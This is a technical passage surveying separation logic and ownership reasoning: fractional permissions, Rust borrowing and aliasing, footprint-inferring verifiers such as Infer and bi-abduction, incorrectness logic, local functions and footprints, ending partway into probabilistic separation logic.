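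Splitting permissions makes recursive data structures harder to describe, because two half permissions may belong to the same cell. With full permissions, x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 1 implies x ≠ y, but x ↦(½) 1 * y ↦(½) 1 does not. Replacing every permission in the definition of a tree with a half gives a definition that also holds for some graphs in which the two branches share nodes. Bornat and colleagues reported in 2005 that extending permissions to such structures was proving difficult.

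Later logics use more specific permissions. According to MPI-SWS's *Concurrency & Local Reasoning*, the deny-guarantee logic has permissions for particular changes, such as changing x from 0 to 1. According to the same page, a resource invariant in the original concurrent logic describes only one state at a time, so proofs of intricate algorithms need many auxiliary variables to record what has happened so far. In Iris, users can define the kind of permission a proof needs.

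### Private data in modules

Ownership also matters in sequential programs. A module is a group of procedures that share some private data. In *Separation and Information Hiding* (2009), O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds use the example of a memory manager that hands out two-cell nodes. It keeps unused nodes in a linked list called the free list, which starts at a private variable f.

```
alloc:   if f = nil then x := cons(0, 0)
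         else (x := f; f := [x + 1])
free:    [x + 1] := f; f := x
```

The client, which is the program that uses the module, sees only these specifications:

```
{emp}        alloc   {x ↦ −, −}
{x ↦ −, −}   free    {emp}
```

The module's invariant, freelist(f), states that f is the start of a list of unused nodes. The implementer proves the body of each procedure with the invariant added to both sides. For free, the proof is:

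```
{freelist(f) * x ↦ −, −}
[x + 1] := f;
{freelist(f) * x ↦ −, f}
{freelist(x)}                -- the node joins the free list
f := x
{freelist(f) * emp}
```

The ordinary frame rule cannot hide freelist(f) from the client, because it applies only to memory that stays the same, and each call changes the free list. O'Hearn and colleagues therefore introduce the hypothetical frame rule. In outline, suppose {P} C {Q} holds for a client C, given the procedures' public specifications. Then {P * R} C {Q * R} also holds if the procedures preserve the private invariant R and C changes the variables in R only by calling those procedures.

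With this rule, the proof of a client that inserts a new node into its own list mentions only three nodes. Without it, the specification of alloc would be {freelist(f)} alloc {freelist(f) * x ↦ −, −}, and the free list would appear at every step of the client's proof. A proof about a program that used ten modules would carry ten such invariants. Changing one module's data structure would also require new specifications for all the procedures that use the module.

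The client may still have a pointer to a node after freeing it. Suppose x is 10 and the client runs free and then [x + 1] := x. Now f is 10 and cell 11 contains 10, so the free list is a cycle. The next call to alloc returns node 10 and sets f to 10 again. The call after that returns the same node, so two parts of the program use it as if each owned it.

Separation logic rules this out because the client has only emp after free, and the write needs x + 1 ↦ −. The client cannot prove a write to cell 10 either, even though it would be harmless because the invariant allows any value there. Calculating the node's address does not help, because a client must own cell 42 to run [42] := 7, and a cell it owns is not in the free list.

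Ownership depends on the specification as well as the code, or as O'Hearn and colleagues put it, "Ownership is in the eye of the Asserter". They describe a queue module that stores values and returns them in order. If the values are addresses, the specification can transfer each address alone, with ownership of the node at that address, or with ownership of a whole linked list. The code is the same in all three cases, but the client may write to the node only if the specification transfers ownership of it. This freedom also allows Reynolds's counterexample, in the form of a module whose invariant is `true`. O'Hearn and colleagues prove that the hypothetical frame rule is sound if either the module invariants or the preconditions of the module's procedures are precise.

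### Uniqueness types

In a program logic, whoever writes the proof has to track ownership by hand or with a tool. Some programming languages build ownership into their type systems, so the compiler checks it in every program. In a language with uniqueness types, a mutable value can have only one live reference at a time. Updating the value in place then has the same visible result as making a changed copy, so one can reason about the program as if values were immutable.

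Cogent is a language of this kind that compiles to C. Its formal semantics gives each value a footprint, the set of pointers that are accessible from it. The two parts of a pair must have disjoint footprints, much as the two sides of * must describe disjoint heaps. Let p be the footprint of a function's input and p′ that of its result. Cogent relies on three properties, which it calls frame conditions:

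| Condition | Cells it covers | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Leak freedom | in p but not p′ | The function has freed them. |
| Fresh allocation | in p′ but not p | They were unused before the call. |
| Inertia | in neither | They keep their contents. |

Proofs of these conditions are automatic for code written in Cogent. But uniqueness types prohibit many useful programs, including any that pass a function both an array and a reference to one of its elements. Programmers write such code in C, and someone then has to prove the conditions for it by hand.

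O'Connor, Linares Arévalo and Rizkallah (2023), in *Uniqueness is Separation*, propose separation logic for this task. They replace the three conditions with one triple, in which ⊛ joins an assertion for each address ℓ in a set with *:

> {⊛ℓ∈p. ℓ ↦ −}  f  {⊛ℓ∈p′. ℓ ↦ −}

To see why the triple is enough, we can split the initial heap into h₀, which contains exactly the cells in p, and h₁, which contains the rest. By the frame rule, the final heap consists of h₁, unchanged, and a separate part that contains exactly the cells in p′. If p is {10, 11} and p′ is {10, 12}, then cell 11 is in neither h₁ nor p′, so the function must have freed it. Cell 12 is separate from h₁ and was not in p, so it was unused before the call.

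This short position paper sketches a proof that the triple implies the frame conditions, so someone verifying the C code can use a standard separation logic tool instead of reasoning directly about heaps and pointers. It does not show that every function with a uniqueness type satisfies the triple.

### Moves and borrows in Rust

Rust is the best-known language with ownership in its type system. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Assigning a value such as a string to another variable moves it. *Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs* (2026) gives an example like this one:

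```
let s1 = String::from("hello");
let s2 = s1;               // the string moves to s2
println!("{}", s1);        // error: s1 no longer owns it
```

The move has the same effect on s1 as put(x) has on the sender in the buffer example, but here the compiler detects the error without a proof.

A program can also lend a value for a limited time, which Rust calls borrowing. A mutable reference (`&mut`) permits reading and writing, while a shared reference (`&`) normally permits only reading. At any time a value may have one active mutable reference or any number of shared ones, but not both. *Place Capability Graphs* (2025) points out that while a shared reference is live, even the lender can only read. Similarly, with fractional permissions, an owner who gives away a share cannot write until it is returned.

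A reference can itself be lent:

```
let mut v = 3;
let a = &mut v;
let b = &mut *a;           // b borrows from a
*b = 4;
*a = 5;                    // b's borrow must be over by now
```

Here v, a and b all lead to the same memory, but the program must use them in a strict order. The compiler would reject the program if it used b again after the last line. *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026) contains a formal proof that a new version of this check accepts only programs that follow the order, in which mutable aliases form a stack with shared references as branches above it.

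The RustBelt project used Iris to prove that Rust's type system is sound. In their 2018 paper, Ralf Jung and colleagues interpret each type as an assertion about the memory that a value of that type owns. They prove each typing rule of a core version of Rust as a theorem in Iris. O'Hearn (2019) considers Iris a natural foundation for Rust because ownership transfer is central to both.

The proof has to account for unsafe code, which Rust permits for operations the compiler cannot check, such as access through raw pointers. Many standard libraries contain unsafe code. RustBelt requires a separate proof that such a library satisfies the assertions for its public types. Programs that use the library and contain no unsafe code of their own are then free of memory errors and data races.

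### Aliasing rules for unsafe Rust

Unsafe code must still respect certain rules about aliasing, because the compiler relies on them to make programs faster. Consider this function:

```
fn f(x: &mut i32, y: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    *x = 4;
    *y = 3;
    *x
}
```

Since x and y are mutable references, the compiler may assume that they are not aliases and return 4 without reading x again. Unsafe code could call f with two references to the same cell, and then the correct result would be 3. Rust classifies such a call as undefined behaviour, so the compiler guarantees nothing about the program. According to *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025), the rules prohibit breaking the exclusivity of a mutable reference or changing data behind a shared one. The exception is data inside UnsafeCell, a type that permits such changes.

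The exact rules are still unsettled. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (2025) compares two proposals, Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows. Stacked Borrows keeps a stack of tags for each memory location, and each tag records what a pointer may do. Tree Borrows uses a tree, which can distinguish several references borrowed from the same source, and it allows some programs that Stacked Borrows prohibits. The paper's own system, CapsLock, enforces a looser rule in hardware. It invalidates conflicting pointers only when the program accesses memory through a pointer, whereas the two proposals can invalidate them as soon as the program borrows. CapsLock therefore misses some violations, but it works on machine code and does not depend on Rust.

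*Towards verifying unsafe Rust programs against Rust's pointer-aliasing restrictions* (2026) reports that verifiers for unsafe Rust such as RefinedRust, Verus and Gillian-Rust ignore the aliasing rules. The paper calls them unsound because a program can pass verification and still have undefined behaviour. The testing tool Miri and the model checker Kani check the rules to some extent, but they do not verify each procedure separately. The paper proposes a program logic for verifying each procedure separately against the rules. The logic is based on the paper's own interpretation of the current rules, which have no formal definition and are likely to become less strict. Other researchers are developing a separation logic for Tree Borrows.

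## Tools that infer footprints, and what they have verified

In the proofs so far, a person chose the frame each time the frame rule was applied at a procedure call. Tools based on separation logic find frames automatically. Some tools also find preconditions, so programmers can run them on code that has no specifications.

### Finding the frame at a call

Smallfoot was the first verification tool for separation logic. The user writes a precondition and a postcondition for each procedure, and an invariant for each loop and each resource that threads share. As Berdine, Calcagno and O'Hearn explain in *Smallfoot* (2006), the tool then searches for a proof by symbolic execution. It goes through the code one command at a time, keeping an assertion that describes every state the program could be in at that point.

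These assertions have a restricted form called a symbolic heap:

> (B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ) ∧ (H₁ * … * Hₘ)

Each B is an equation or inequation that does not depend on the heap, and each H describes a cell, a list or a tree. A symbolic heap is therefore little more than a collection of separate pieces of memory, and a write to a cell replaces one piece.

At a call, the current assertion A usually describes more memory than the procedure's precondition B. Frame inference is the problem of finding an assertion F for which

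> A ⊢ B * F

where ⊢ means "implies". If Q is the procedure's postcondition, the assertion after the call is Q * F. The definition in MPI-SWS's *Mechanized Program Verification and Analysis with Separation Logic* asks for the strongest F, since a weaker one would discard information about the caller's memory. For the second recursive call in deletetree, the procedure that frees a tree, the assertions are:

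```
current assertion A     p ↦ i, j * tree(j)
precondition B          tree(j)
frame F                 p ↦ i, j
after the call          emp * p ↦ i, j
```

Here it is enough to find tree(j) in A and remove it, but simple matching does not always work. Let list(x) mean that x is the start of a list that ends in nil, where each node is a single cell containing the address of the next. Suppose A is x ↦ y * list(y) * z ↦ 0 and the procedure needs list(x). No piece of A is list(x), but the first two pieces together imply it, so F is z ↦ 0. Smallfoot handles such cases by trying to prove that A implies B alone. If A describes extra cells, the proof cannot be completed, and the cells left over when the attempt ends are the frame.

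If the required memory is missing, the tool reports an error. In one example, a program allocates a cell at x, copies the pointer to y, and starts two threads that write through x and y. The threads need x ↦ − * y ↦ −, but the program has only one cell, so Smallfoot rejects the program, which has a data race. Smallfoot accepts the program if x and y point to separate cells.

Smallfoot checks the shapes of data structures but not their contents, and its assertions cannot describe graphs. It can verify that the one-pointer buffer from the previous section has no memory errors or races. VeriFast, a later tool, uses a similar method for the heap and passes facts about other data to an SMT solver. O'Hearn (2019) mentions that VeriFast's developers have verified industrial code, including Java Card programs and device drivers written in C.

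### Analysing whole programs

The next tools also inferred loop invariants. SpaceInvader, an academic tool, verified that Linux and Windows device drivers of up to 10,000 lines use pointers safely. SLAyer, a similar tool that Microsoft used internally, found tens of memory errors in Windows drivers. Such code can use complicated data structures. One Windows driver had five circular doubly linked lists that shared a header node, and three of these lists contained further lists.

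Both tools analysed whole programs. They started at the main procedure or another entry point and followed the calls from there, sometimes analysing the same procedure many times. This is too slow for the tens of millions of lines of code that a large company can have.

The tools also needed a precondition for the entry point, or extra code to set up realistic data structures. In *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction*, Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues (2011) recall studying a program for days or weeks before they could run SpaceInvader on it. In 2008, Calcagno asked what prevented such tools from analysing millions of lines of code, and O'Hearn answered that people had to supply the preconditions. He proposed an analysis that would take any procedure, without annotations or knowledge of its callers, and generate a precondition close to its footprint.

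### Bi-abduction

The philosopher Charles Peirce used the word abduction for the inference of a hypothesis that would explain an observation. In program analysis, the hypothesis is a missing part of the precondition. Bi-abduction combines this with frame inference. Given A and B, the problem is to find both M and F so that

> A * M ⊢ B * F

M, called the anti-frame, describes memory that the command needs but A does not provide. F is the frame, as before.

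Not every solution is useful. Taking M to be B and F to be A always makes the implication true, but if A is x ↦ 3 and B is x ↦ −, no state satisfies A * M, so the resulting precondition would be useless. With the magic wand, one could take M to be A −* B and F to be emp, but this only restates the problem. The tool therefore looks for a symbolic heap M that adds as little as possible.

The two writes that build a pair of cells pointing to each other show how the method discovers a precondition:

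```
[x] := y;
[y] := x
```

The analysis starts from emp, as if the program needed no memory. By the axiom for a single cell, the first write needs x ↦ −, so the first problem is

> emp * M ⊢ x ↦ − * F

The solution is M = x ↦ − and F = emp. The analysis adds M to the precondition and carries on as if the cell had been there from the start. After the write, the current assertion is x ↦ y. The second write needs y ↦ −, which gives the problem

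> x ↦ y * M ⊢ y ↦ − * F

Now M = y ↦ − and F = x ↦ y. The frame rule preserves F during the write. The analysis keeps these records:

| | Precondition so far | Current assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | emp | emp |
| After [x] := y | x ↦ − | x ↦ y |
| After [y] := x | x ↦ − * y ↦ − | x ↦ y * y ↦ x |

It has found the triple

> {x ↦ − * y ↦ −} [x] := y; [y] := x {x ↦ y * y ↦ x}

This is more general than the triple proved by hand earlier, which required both cells to contain 0. It still leaves out the safe case x = y, where a single cell is enough and the program makes that cell point to itself. The second problem has a solution for this case, where M is x = y and adds no cell, but the algorithm of Calcagno and colleagues ignores such aliases.

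Neither write changes a variable, so M means the same at the start of the program as it does before the second write. In programs that do change variables, the analysis gives each variable's initial value an extra name and states the precondition using those names.

Procedure calls work in the same way. Calcagno and colleagues use a procedure foo with the specification

> {list(x) * list(y)} foo(x, y) {list(x)}

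and a second procedure that calls it twice:

```
q(y):
    x := cons(nil); z := cons(nil);
    foo(x, y);
    foo(x, z);
    return x
```

Before the first call, the current assertion is x ↦ nil * z ↦ nil. The call needs a list at y, which is missing, and it does not need the cell at z. So M is list(y), F is z ↦ nil, and the assertion after the call is list(x) * z ↦ nil. The second call needs exactly this memory, so nothing is missing or left over. The result is {list(y)} q(y) {list(ret)}, where ret is the returned value. The analysis found it using foo's specification, without foo's code or any information about q's callers.

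### Guessing preconditions for loops

A loop that frees a list one node at a time would make this method run forever. Let X be the initial value of x. The first pass needs X ↦ X′, the second also needs X′ ↦ X″, and each further pass needs another cell. The analysis stops this by replacing two consecutive cells with a list segment of unknown length:

> X ↦ X′ * X′ ↦ X″  becomes  ls(X, X″)

When the loop ends, the last pointer is nil, so the precondition becomes ls(X, nil), which means the same as list(X).

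This replacement is a guess, because the weaker precondition also covers lists that the analysis has not considered. Weakening a description of the current state in the same way would be safe, since the two cells imply the list segment. Calcagno and colleagues justify the guess by observing that few programs are safe on lists of length two or three but not four. A second analysis then tries to prove the program safe from each proposed precondition and discards those for which it fails.

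A prototype of this method, called Abductor, found a safe precondition for 12 of 13 small list programs. The preconditions were often close to the footprint. For a program that appends the list at y to the list at x, the precondition was list(x), because the program never reads the second list. Adding code that frees the combined list changed the precondition to list(x) * list(y). Abductor failed on a program that merges two sorted lists. That program may reach the end of only one list, and which one depends on the values in the lists. Abductor did not track these values, and the second analysis rejected all 30 candidate preconditions.

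### Results on large programs

Calcagno and colleagues then ran Abductor on complete open-source projects, with a limit of one second for each procedure. These are some of the results:

| Program | Lines of C | Procedures | With a specification | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel 2.6.30 | 3,032,000 | 143,768 | 60.0% | 160 |
| OpenSSL 0.9.8g | 224,000 | 4,982 | 67.3% | 24 |
| Bind 9.5.0 | 167,000 | 4,384 | 39.7% | 20 |
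| Apache 2.2.8 | 102,000 | 2,032 | 52.5% | 9 |

The fourth column gives the share of procedures for which Abductor found at least one specification with a precondition that some state satisfies. Each of these specifications comes with a proof that the procedure commits no pointer errors when its precondition holds. Abductor did not verify the Linux kernel as a whole, because it found no such specification for 40 per cent of the procedures, and a precondition can be so narrow that the real callers do not meet it. In a Windows driver of about 10,000 lines, Abductor found specifications for all 121 procedures, but one had a precondition so narrow that it ruled out many paths through the code. The result was therefore weaker than SpaceInvader's earlier proof for the same driver.

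The proofs also depend on simplifications, since Abductor ignored concurrency and assumed that unknown library procedures had no side effects. Most specifications were simple, because few procedures traverse a data structure. In the mail server Cyrus imapd, only about 1 per cent of procedures had preconditions with complex structures.

A tool that infers footprints can analyse large programs because it does not need a description of the whole program's memory to analyse one procedure. Abductor could load one file at a time, and if it failed on one procedure, it could still analyse others. In contrast, once a whole-program analysis meets a data structure that its assertions describe badly, its results for the rest of the program may be useless too.

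### Infer and code changes

Calcagno, Distefano and O'Hearn founded Monoidics in 2009 to develop this method into a commercial tool, Infer. Facebook bought the company in 2013. Facebook's programmers were making thousands of changes a day to a codebase of millions of lines. Infer analysed each change and posted its findings as comments in the change's code review.

Bi-abduction made this possible because it produces a specification for each procedure, which the tool can store. When someone edits a procedure, Infer computes a new specification for it and reuses the stored ones for the procedures it calls. O'Hearn considers this reuse more important than the ability to handle large programs. Even an analysis whose running time grew linearly with program size would usually be too slow if it had to start again for every change.

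Meta, formerly Facebook, still uses Infer. According to Infer's website in late 2025, the tool checked every code modification for a wide range of projects, including Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to its change log, a newer analysis called Pulse replaced the original bi-abduction analysis as the default for memory errors, and version 1.3.0, whose release notes appeared in May 2026, removed the original altogether. Pulse also analyses procedures separately. Researchers who build on Pulse still use bi-abduction, for example in an extension that proves that programs can run forever.

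### Proving that a bug exists

The older analysis tried to prove a procedure safe and reported a possible bug where the proof failed. A failed proof may mean only that the analysis was too imprecise. Of 84 possible memory leaks that Abductor reported in Cyrus imapd, Calcagno and colleagues judged 19 real and 26 false, and could not easily decide about the other 39.

Incorrectness logic avoids this problem by reversing the meaning of a triple. A Hoare triple requires every run from a state in P to end in a state in Q. An incorrectness triple [P] C [Q] requires every state in Q to be the result of some run from a state in P. If Q describes an error, the triple proves that the error can happen. For a write through a null pointer, the axiom is

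> [x = nil] [x] := v [er: x = nil]

where "er" marks a run that ends in an error and "ok" marks a normal one. An analysis can ignore some of a program's paths without making such a triple false, since the triple makes no claim about states outside Q.

Incorrectness separation logic adds the separating conjunction to these triples. According to the slides *Incorrectness Logic for Scalable Bug Detection*, the frame rule is unsound for them in the usual model of the heap. Freeing a cell shows why:

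```
from    [10 ↦ 3]            dispose(10)   [ok: emp]
infer   [10 ↦ 3 * 10 ↦ 5]   dispose(10)   [ok: emp * 10 ↦ 5]    -- wrong
```

No state satisfies the second precondition, so a Hoare triple with that precondition would be trivially true. But the incorrectness triple requires that some run reach a state in which cell 10 contains 5, and that run has no state to start from. A model in which the heap never shrinks fixes this. Freeing cell 10 leaves a record that the cell has been freed, which is incompatible with the frame 10 ↦ 5. No state then satisfies the postcondition either, so the frame rule is sound again.

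*Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) describes Pulse-X, an analyser built on this logic. It found 41 bugs in the cryptographic library OpenSSL, 15 of them previously unknown. Pulse-X distinguishes latent errors from manifest ones. A procedure that writes through its argument has a latent error, because it fails only if a caller passes a null pointer. If a caller always passes a null pointer, the caller itself has a manifest error, which none of its own callers can avoid. This distinction determines which errors Pulse-X reports, so that developers don't receive too many doubtful warnings. Infer's documentation for Pulse describes a similar rule, under which Pulse reports an error only when the conditions on the path to it hold regardless of input.

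By a theorem about the logic, every bug it identifies is real, provided the analyser has an accurate description of the code. One OpenSSL developer rejected a report about a missing check for a failed allocation, saying that the allocation function, app_malloc, never returns after a failure. If so, the reported error cannot happen.

### The cost of complete proofs

Neither a proof of pointer safety nor a list of bugs shows that a program computes the right result. For that, a person usually has to write a detailed specification and guide the proof in a proof assistant such as Coq. O'Hearn (2019) gives figures for three such projects:

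| Program | Code in C | Coq |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL's HMAC | 134 lines | 2,832 lines |
| Modules of the µC/OS-II kernel | 1,300 lines | 216,000 lines |
| The FSCQ file system | none | 31,000 lines |

HMAC checks that a message comes from someone who knows a secret key and that nobody has altered it. Its proof needed about 21 lines of Coq for each line of C, while the kernel's proof needed about 166. FSCQ has no C code because its developers wrote both the program and the proof in Coq. A similar file system without a proof has about 3,000 lines of C.

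The kernel project verified the scheduler, the interrupt handlers and the message queues of a commercial operating system. The researchers spent four person-years on the general framework and one more on the first module. The remaining modules, about 900 lines of C, took only six person-months. The researchers verified roughly four or five times as many lines per month in these modules as in the first, so much of the effort went into building the framework and learning to use it. FSCQ's developers also found that changing the verified code and its proof took less work than the initial development.

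Specifications can also be reused between proofs. In one verification of concurrent algorithms, a stack uses a memory allocator, which uses a lock. The stack's proof depends on the allocator's specification, and the allocator's proof depends on the lock's specification, so the lock can be replaced with a different implementation without changing either proof.

Researchers have applied all three kinds of method to OpenSSL, though not to the same version or the same parts:

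| Method | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Abductor | Specifications for 67.3% of the procedures, with proofs of pointer safety | Whether callers meet the preconditions, and whether the results are correct |
| Pulse-X | 41 bugs | Whether there are others |
| Coq | A proof that the HMAC code is correct and secure | The rest of the library |

A bug finder can check a whole library without any specifications, but a procedure in which it finds no bugs may still be wrong. The HMAC proof covers every input that its precondition allows, but Coq can check only that the code satisfies the specification, not that the specification describes what users need.

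## What a frame rule requires in general

The soundness proof for heaps needs only a way to combine separate heaps, and commands that leave extra memory alone. It does not depend on what the cells contain or how addresses work. *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic*, by Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang, states these conditions in a general form, so that one proof covers many kinds of state.

### Separation algebras

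A separation algebra is a set of states with an empty state u and an operation • that combines two states into a larger one. The operation is partial, which means that some pairs of states have no combination. It obeys four laws:

```
σ • τ = τ • σ                   the order does not matter
(σ • τ) • ρ = σ • (τ • ρ)       nor does the grouping
σ • u = σ                       the empty state adds nothing
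σ • τ = σ • τ′  ⇒  τ = τ′       removing a part leaves a unique remainder
```

In the first two laws, either both sides are defined and equal or both are undefined. An assertion is a set of states, and P * Q is true of every state that combines a state in P with a state in Q.

Heaps form a separation algebra in which two heaps combine if they have no address in common. Heaps with fractional permissions form another, in which two parts may contain the same cell if they agree on its value and their shares add up to at most 1:

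```
heaps          {10: 7} • {11: 3}          =  {10: 7, 11: 3}
               {10: 7} • {10: 7}             undefined

permissions    {10: 7 (½)} • {10: 7 (½)}  =  {10: 7 (1)}
               {10: 7 (½)} • {10: 8 (½)}     undefined: different values
               {10: 7 (1)} • {10: 7 (½)}     undefined: more than a whole share
```

In another example from Calcagno and colleagues, • divides the values of variables as well as the heap, so the frame rule needs no side condition about modified variables.

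### Local functions

In this setting a command is a function f that takes a starting state to the set of its possible final states. The set is empty if the command never finishes. If the command can fault, f(σ) is a special value ⊤, which counts as larger than every set. Combining ⊤ with anything gives ⊤ again. The function is local if, whenever σ and τ can be combined,

> f(σ • τ) ⊑ f(σ) * {τ}

where ⊑ means "is contained in". If f is safe from σ, then every run from the larger state leaves τ as it was, next to a result that f could have produced from σ alone. This one condition covers both safety monotonicity and the frame property.

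A function that sets every cell in the heap to 0 is not local. Let σ be {10: 2} and τ be {11: 2}. On the combined heap, locality requires the result {10: 0, 11: 2}, but the function produces {10: 0, 11: 0}.

The ordinary write [10] := 0 is local only because it faults when cell 10 is missing. If it did nothing in that case, locality with the empty heap for σ and {10: 2} for τ would require cell 10 to contain 2 after the write, but the write sets it to 0. Since the write does fault on the empty heap, f(σ) is ⊤, and the condition imposes no restriction for that σ.

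The frame rule now takes a few lines to prove. Assume that {P} f {Q} is true, and take any state that satisfies P * F. It has the form σ • τ, with P true of σ and F true of τ. Since f(σ) is contained in Q, we have

> f(σ • τ) ⊑ f(σ) * {τ} ⊑ Q * F

which is what {P * F} f {Q * F} requires. The converse also holds: if the frame rule is sound for a command, the command is local. Local functions remain local when a program runs them in sequence, chooses between them or repeats them, so one needs to check only the primitive commands of a language. Calcagno and colleagues show that the same check is enough for the concurrent logic.

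Whether a function is local depends on how states combine, as Raza and Gardner (2009) show in *Footprints in Local Reasoning* with an example about numbers. If the states are integers and • is addition, adding 5 is local, because f(3 + 4) and f(3) + 4 are both 12. Doubling is not, because f(3 + 4) is 14 but f(3) + 4 is 10. If the states are positive integers and • is multiplication, doubling is local, because f(3 · 4) and f(3) · 4 are both 24. Adding 5 is not, because f(3 · 4) is 17 but f(3) · 4 is 32.

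### What a footprint is

So far, "footprint" has meant the part of the state that a command needs in order to run and may change. O'Hearn's first idea for an exact definition was the smallest state on which the command is safe. For dispose(10), this is a heap with only cell 10. A specification covering only the smallest safe states should then determine everything else through the frame rule.

Hongseok Yang found that this does not work. Raza and Gardner give a simplified version of his counterexample, a program that allocates a cell and frees it again:

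```
AD:   x := new(); dispose(x)
```

The smallest heap on which AD is safe is the empty one, where its specification is {emp} AD {emp}. With the frame 10 ↦ 5, this gives the first of the following triples. But the second triple is also true:

```
{10 ↦ 5}   AD   {10 ↦ 5}
{10 ↦ 5}   AD   {10 ↦ 5 ∧ x ≠ 10}
```

The variable x still contains the address of the freed cell. That address cannot be 10, because cell 10 was already in use when the program made the allocation. This fact does not follow from the specification for the empty heap, because with no cells in use at the start, x may end up as 10.

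Raza and Gardner's definition compares what a function does on a state with what its behaviour on smaller states already implies. By locality, each smaller part σ′ of a state σ limits the possible results on σ. Taking all these limits together gives the local limit:

> L(σ) = the intersection of f(σ′) * {σ − σ′} over all parts σ′ smaller than σ

Here σ − σ′ is what remains of σ after removing σ′. The state σ is a footprint of f if f(σ) is strictly smaller than L(σ), so that f does something on σ that one could not have predicted from smaller states. For AD, where every state in the table also includes the variable x, the comparison is:

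| Heap | Final values of x allowed by smaller states | Actual final values of x | Footprint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no limit, since AD faults without x | any address | yes |
| cell 10 | any address | any address except 10 | yes |
| cells 10 and 11 | any address except 10 and 11 | any address except 10 and 11 | no |

In the last row, the heap with only cell 10 rules out 10 and the heap with only cell 11 rules out 11, so the heap with both cells rules out nothing more. The footprints of AD are therefore the empty heap and every heap with one cell.

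A complete specification is a set of triples from which every other true triple about the function follows. Raza and Gardner prove that a state is a footprint exactly when every complete specification covers it. If no state can be divided forever, covering the footprints is also enough for completeness, and the smallest complete specification covers only them.

Fractional permissions can be divided without limit, so whether there is a smallest complete specification depends on the command. The footprint of a write is a cell with share 1. A read is safe with any share. A specification of a read for shares up to ½ is complete, but so is one for shares up to ¼, and there is no smallest complete specification.

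The trouble with AD comes from how heaps represent free memory. A heap with only cell 10 also records that every other address is free, which is a fact about the whole memory. Raza and Gardner construct another model in which the set of free addresses is a separate resource that a command must own before it can allocate or free a cell. In this model, the footprints of every program are its smallest safe states, as O'Hearn had expected.

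### When a small change affects the whole structure

A program can write to a few cells and still affect facts about many others. *Context-Aware Separation Logic* (Meyer, Wies and Wolff, 2023) illustrates this with a binary search tree, where smaller keys are to the left of a node and larger keys are to the right. To remove the key 4 from the tree below, the program copies the next larger key, 6, into the node that contained 4. It then unlinks and frees the node that 6 came from.

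```
        4                       6
      /   \                   /   \
     1     8                 1     8
      \   / \                 \     \
       3 6   9                 3     9

      before                   after
```

The proof must show that the tree contains the same keys afterwards as before, except 4. One way is to attach ghost information to each node in the form of its inset, the set of keys for which a search passes through that node.

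| Node | Does the program write to it? | Inset before | Inset after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | keys above 4 | keys above 6 |
| 1 | no | keys below 4 | keys below 6 |
| 3 | no | keys between 1 and 4 | keys between 1 and 6 |
| 9 | no | keys above 8 | keys above 8 |

The insets of nodes 1 and 3 change although the program never touches those nodes. In a larger tree, the same happens to every node on the path from 1 down to the rightmost node of the left subtree, and to every node on the path from the root to the removed node. These paths can have any length, so the footprint has no fixed bound.

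The ordinary frame rule does not help here. Two parts of an annotated tree combine only if their insets are consistent, and after the removal the changed nodes no longer fit a frame that contains the old insets. Under the locality condition, the command must therefore count as faulting on any state that leaves out an affected node.

The frame rule has to work for every frame that someone might add. Meyer and colleagues observe that if the frame is known in advance, a weaker condition is enough: the command may change the frame as long as the assertion about it stays true. They call such a frame a context and write it in front of the triple:

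> c | {P} C {Q}  means  {P * c} C {Q * c}

For the search tree, P describes the three nodes that take part in the removal, and c describes the other affected nodes without giving their exact insets. c requires only that a search for each node's key would end at that node. In the example, a search for 3 still ends at node 3, whose inset has grown. Node 8's inset has lost the keys from 4 to 6 but still contains the node's own key. The proof can use one argument for the whole left subtree, because every affected inset there grows by the same keys.

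The rule that removes c from the main proof is sound if the command's effect satisfies a condition that Meyer and colleagues call mediation:

> f(P * c) ⊑ f_c(P) * c

Here f_c is a version of the command that may depend on c. Locality requires the exact contents of the frame to stay unchanged, whereas mediation requires only that c remain true. The prover has to find a suitable c, and loses any information that c does not record. If c is too weak, the caller may lack a fact it needs later, and if c is too precise, the command will not preserve c.

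In their other main example, several threads search a shared table, and the proof keeps a registry of searches in progress, with the value that each one will return. When another thread stores a value, every search waiting for that value takes effect at the same moment, so a write to a single cell can change the entire registry. For the context, Meyer and colleagues choose an assertion that is true of the current registry and of every registry that later operations could produce from it, so any such operation preserves the assertion by construction.

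They added the method for trees to a proof checker and used it to verify three search trees for concurrent programs, including the operations that reorganise them. According to the paper, these were the first formal proofs for the three trees.

### Parts that are separate only for the user

The user of a module may be able to treat two things as separate even though the implementation stores them in shared memory. This is fictional separation. Suppose the search tree implements a set of numbers. For the user, the state can be a table that records, for each number, whether it is in the set. Two tables combine if they have no number in common. The specification of removal then mentions one number, and the frame rule can add another:

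```
from    {4: in}            remove(4)   {4: out}
infer   {4: in * 3: in}    remove(4)   {4: out * 3: in}
```

The numbers 3 and 4 are not separate in memory, because both belong to one tree and a search for 3 starts at the node that contains 4. Removing 4 writes to that node but never changes whether 3 is in the set, so the operation is local on tables.

The implementer has to justify the fiction by proving that each operation on one number preserves the answers for all other numbers. Meyer and colleagues attribute large footprints to this requirement. An insertion may write a single cell, but if the user's assertion describes the contents of the whole set, the implementer has to reason about the whole tree.

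Ghost state can also have its own rule for combining parts. In the registry example, each part contains some of the searches in progress and a history of all the values stored so far. Two parts combine only if they have the same history and no search in common, so they share the history but not the searches. Fractional permissions already allowed parts to share a cell in a similar way.

### Statistical independence

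In a program that makes random choices, two variables can occupy different cells and still be related. In *A Probabilistic Separation Logic*, Barthe, Hsu and Liao (2019) therefore redefine the separating conjunction P * Q to be true if P and Q are both true and the variables in P are statistically independent of those in Q. Two variables are independent if the probability of each pair of values is the product of the values' separate probabilities.

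Let X and Y be two coins, with 0 for tails and 1 for heads. In one program, we toss each coin separately. In another, we toss X and copy the result to Y.

| Values of X, Y | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tosses | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
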